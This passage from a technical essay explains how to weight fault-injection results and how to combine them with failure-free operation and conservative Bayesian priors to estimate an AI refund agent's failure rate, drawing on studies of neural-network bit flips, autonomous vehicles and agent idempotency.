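Namesakes make up 79% of real faults and 33% of the injections, so each namesake result has a weight of 2.4. Each merged-file result has a weight of 0.024. The weighted failure probability is 3.4%, which for 2.52 faults gives 0.086 expected failures, the same as before.

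Leaving out the weights is an easy mistake, even with hardware. Experimenters often inject one bit flip to represent all the possible flips of that bit while a value sits in memory, because a flip at any moment in that period has the same effect. A value that sits there longer is more likely to be hit, so its result should count for more. In one program that Schirmeier and colleagues tested, the share of injected faults that caused a failure was 46% before weighting and 13% after.

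Weighting also lets an experimenter put injections where they are most useful. The most precise estimate comes from dividing them in proportion to

fᵢ√(cᵢ(1 − cᵢ)).

Based on a rough first guess at each cᵢ, the smaller retailer would divide 900 injections into about 500 for namesakes, 380 for out-of-date details and 20 for merged files. The resulting estimate would be about as precise as one from 1,300 injections divided equally. Merged files get so few because, at their recorded frequency, an error in the 80% figure hardly affects the total.

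*TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to bit flips in neural networks. The same flip can be harmless in one number and ruinous in another, so the method groups numbers that the flip changes in a similar way. It injects more errors into groups that are common or hard to predict, then weights each group's results by how often the group occurs. This needed up to 72 times fewer injections than an earlier method. The researchers also checked their estimates against an exhaustive set of injections on a small network.

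Bires and colleagues could count the groups exactly by running the network without faults, but the retailer can't do this for merged files. Their study also considers only single, independent flips and doesn't assess whether those are realistic, so it gives a failure probability per flip, not a failure rate per hour.

Some experimenters choose faults for their expected damage. *ISimDL* (2023) favours the parts of a neural network that most influence its output and can add some faults chosen uniformly at random. Anyone who wants an average from such a test has to weight the results to correct for this preference, though weighting cannot account for faults that the experimenter never injects.

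### Ranges and an allowance for unknown faults

The figure of 0.086 is less precise than it looks because it depends partly on a single merged file. The table gives a 95% interval for each number. The last column multiplies the low ends together and the high ends together.

| Fault | Field rate per 1,000 task-hours | Conditional failure probability | Failures per 1,000 task-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
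| Namesake's record | 1.6 to 2.4 | 0.2% to 2.9% | 0.003 to 0.07 |
| Out-of-date bank details | 0.32 to 0.74 | 7% to 14% | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Merged customer file | 0.0005 to 0.11 | 75% to 84% | 0.0004 to 0.09 |

Setting all six numbers to their lowest values, then to their highest, gives a range of 0.03 to 0.27, but they are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If their errors are independent, the usual approximation gives about 0.05 to 0.17. Most of the upward uncertainty comes from merged files, and almost all of that comes from the field count, so another thousand injections of that fault would barely narrow the range.

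These ranges cover only counting error, so the retailer should add an allowance for faults missing from its list. The larger retailer found that 3 of 20 real failures had causes it had never injected. If 15% of failures at the smaller retailer also come from missing causes, its total is 0.086/0.85 = 0.10. At 34%, the upper limit from those 20 failures, the total is 0.13. Using another company's percentage is crude, but leaving out the allowance assumes that the list is complete.

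### Adding failure-free operation

Actual use exposes the agent to every fault, including those nobody thought of. Suppose the smaller retailer runs its agent for 10,000 task-hours, checks every payment and finds no failures. The zero-failure bound is then 0.3 failures per 1,000 task-hours, which is compatible with 0.086 but doesn't confirm it.

| Possible truth | Failures per 1,000 task-hours | Chance of 10,000 clean task-hours |
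|---|---|---|
| The three faults, correctly weighted | 0.086 | 42% |
| The same, plus repeated payments | 0.186 | 16% |
| The three faults, with merged files ten times as common | 0.23 | 10% |
| The unweighted average | 0.76 | 0.05% |

The clean record is enough to reject the unweighted average, but any of the other three could easily be true. Lowering the bound to 0.086 would take about 35,000 clean hours. An agent that fails at that rate has a 5% chance of running that long without a failure.

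A 95% bound also doesn't mean a 95% chance that the agent is good enough. Berk and colleagues work through a case in which one system in five meets its target. If half of the good systems and 5% of the bad ones pass the test, nearly 30% of those that pass are bad. That figure depends on what share of the systems were good before testing.

Bayesian inference includes that earlier knowledge explicitly. It starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and updates it with the new record. A common choice of prior, the gamma distribution, works like an imaginary earlier record. A gamma prior centred on 0.086 failures per 1,000 hours, with 95% of its probability between 0.04 and 0.16, is equivalent to a record of 8 failures in 93,000 hours. Adding 10,000 hours without a failure lowers the estimate to 8/103, or 0.078 per 1,000 hours.

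The clean record barely matters because this prior gives the injection results as much weight as 93,000 hours of real use. That seems far too much, because the prior's range is about as wide as the counting error alone and does not allow for missing faults or unrealistic injections.

### Assuming the worst prior

Strigini and others have developed a more cautious approach, **conservative Bayesian inference**. The analyst states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the analyst specifies more of the prior.

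Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to self-driving cars. Suppose an analyst believes with probability θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most p, a higher value. The worst prior puts the good systems exactly at ε and the bad ones just above p, where they are hardest to tell apart. After n failure-free hours, the confidence in the claim is at least

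θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

The retailer could base θ on the injection results, the field frequencies and the allowance for unknown faults. If it is 80% confident beforehand that the rate is at most 0.1 per 1,000 task-hours, it needs about 7,800 clean task-hours to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.3. If it is only 50% confident beforehand, it needs about 14,700.

The effect is larger for Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an analyst who starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than humans needs only 69 million miles, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

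Choosing θ is still a judgement, and a manufacturer has an incentive to choose a high value. But however many failure-free hours the retailer collects, the method doesn't let it claim a limit below 0.1, because the retailer has given no reason to believe in anything better. Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a limit differs from the one that gives the highest average failure rate, and confusing them makes the result too optimistic.

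A new version needs its own reliability argument. Suppose the old car has driven the 69 million miles, and the analyst is 99% confident that the new one is no worse. The new car then needs about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the old car needed in total, because the analyst has a much weaker reason to trust the new design than they had to trust the old one.

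The effect of a single failure on a reliability assessment can depend on how much detail the log records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a car's safety monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. A sceptic might believe that a good monitor never raises false alarms. If the log shows a false alarm, the sceptic's confidence in the monitor drops to zero, and no amount of clean operation restores it. If the log records only that a failure occurred, and not which type, confidence can recover.

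A less detailed log therefore makes the monitor look better, even though the calculation is meant to be cautious. Assuming a minimum rate for each kind of failure makes recovery possible again, but the analyst has to justify those minimums. The retailer should at least record what kind of wrong payment occurred.

Repetitive test cases can also make a clean record misleading. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if runs may depend on one another, additional clean runs can eventually reduce conservative confidence. An agent with a true rate of 0.086 would get through 100,000 hours cleanly only about once in 5,000 tries. A bad agent could do it every time if it kept meeting the same easy cases, so the retailer should check its test cases when a record looks too good.

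### What injection can show without a field rate

Defenders of injection can reply that they mostly use it to find weak safeguards, which doesn't require knowing the field rate. Popov and Strigini, despite their doubts, agree that injection is useful for debugging.

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), for example, deals with the repeated payments that the smaller retailer left off its list. Xu interrupted an agent's software at chosen moments, such as after it had changed a record but before it had noted the change. The agent's proposed actions came from 96 stored model replies, so every design was tested on the same actions.

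In 200 interrupted or repeated actions, three simpler designs each carried out the action twice in 117 cases. The full design, which logs each action and gives it an identity that the receiving system can recognise, never did. When Xu switched off the step that runs after a crash to check what had happened, the design still never repeated an action, but it left unresolved all 100 actions that had gone through just before a crash. A retailer using that version would avoid a second payment but wouldn't know whether the first had arrived. The retailer can act on these results without knowing how often its servers crash.

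Designs can be ranked in the same way if one does at least as well as the other on every fault and doesn't encounter more faults. Its failure rate is then no higher, whatever the fault frequencies are. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* compares agents under injected faults and concludes that larger models aren't necessarily more tolerant of them, which is a finding about relative performance.

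The ranking becomes uncertain when each design handles some kinds of error better than the other. Suppose a second refund agent fails on 3% of namesakes, 10% of out-of-date details and 20% of merged files. Its unweighted average is 11%, compared with the first agent's 30%. With the recorded field rates, however, it makes 0.114 wrong payments per 1,000 task-hours, while the first agent makes 0.086. If merged files are ten times as common as the clerks noticed, the second agent is better, with 0.15 wrong payments per 1,000 task-hours to the first agent's 0.23.

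Xu's full design has a weakness of this kind. It doesn't mark an action as finished without a stored record, so 75 of 100 faults injected into the writing of that record left an action unresolved. It also handled actions at only about a seventh of the simplest design's rate. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how often each problem occurs.

A safeguard can also expose a program to more faults. Schirmeier and colleagues tested a program before and after adding protection against memory errors. The share of faults that caused a failure fell from 13% to about 1%. But the protected program ran 32 times as long and used nearly twice the memory, so it was exposed to about 61 times as many faults, and its failures per run rose almost sixfold. An extra check in the refund agent could also increase failures if it requires several more lookups.

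Rankings can depend on where the experimenter looks for failures. In the equal-rate Belle II test, one stage lasted 142 microseconds, the second-longest of the four, when Sotiropoulos and colleagues used the existing monitors. When they also monitored the connections between stages, they detected its failures much sooner, and its time fell to 30 microseconds, the shortest of the four.

Popov and Strigini's objection is strongest for comparisons of finished software products. Planting the same bugs in two products shows how well each handles those bugs, but each product also has its own bugs, which may be nothing like the planted ones, so the better product could score worse. Popov and Strigini would still accept such a test as a minimum standard that any competent developer should meet.

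| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A safeguard has a gap | One injected fault that gets through, and a real fault that could do the same |
| The agent survives a certain fault at least 99% of the time | About 300 independent, realistic injections without a failure, in the kinds of request where the fault occurs |
| One design is more reliable than another | The same faults injected into both, and either a better result on every fault or field frequencies, plus a check that the better design doesn't meet more faults |
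| Known faults cause about 0.086 failures per 1,000 task-hours | Conditional failure probabilities, field frequencies with ranges, and a check for faults that occur together |
| The agent's total failure rate is about 0.1 per 1,000 task-hours | All of the evidence for known faults, an allowance for unknown ones, and a field record that doesn't contradict the total |
| The failure rate is below 0.3 per 1,000 task-hours, whatever the cause | About 10,000 failure-free task-hours on fresh, real cases, with someone checking every payment |
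| A new version is at least as reliable as the old one | Repeated injections, field hours on the new version, and a stated reason to expect that it is no worse |
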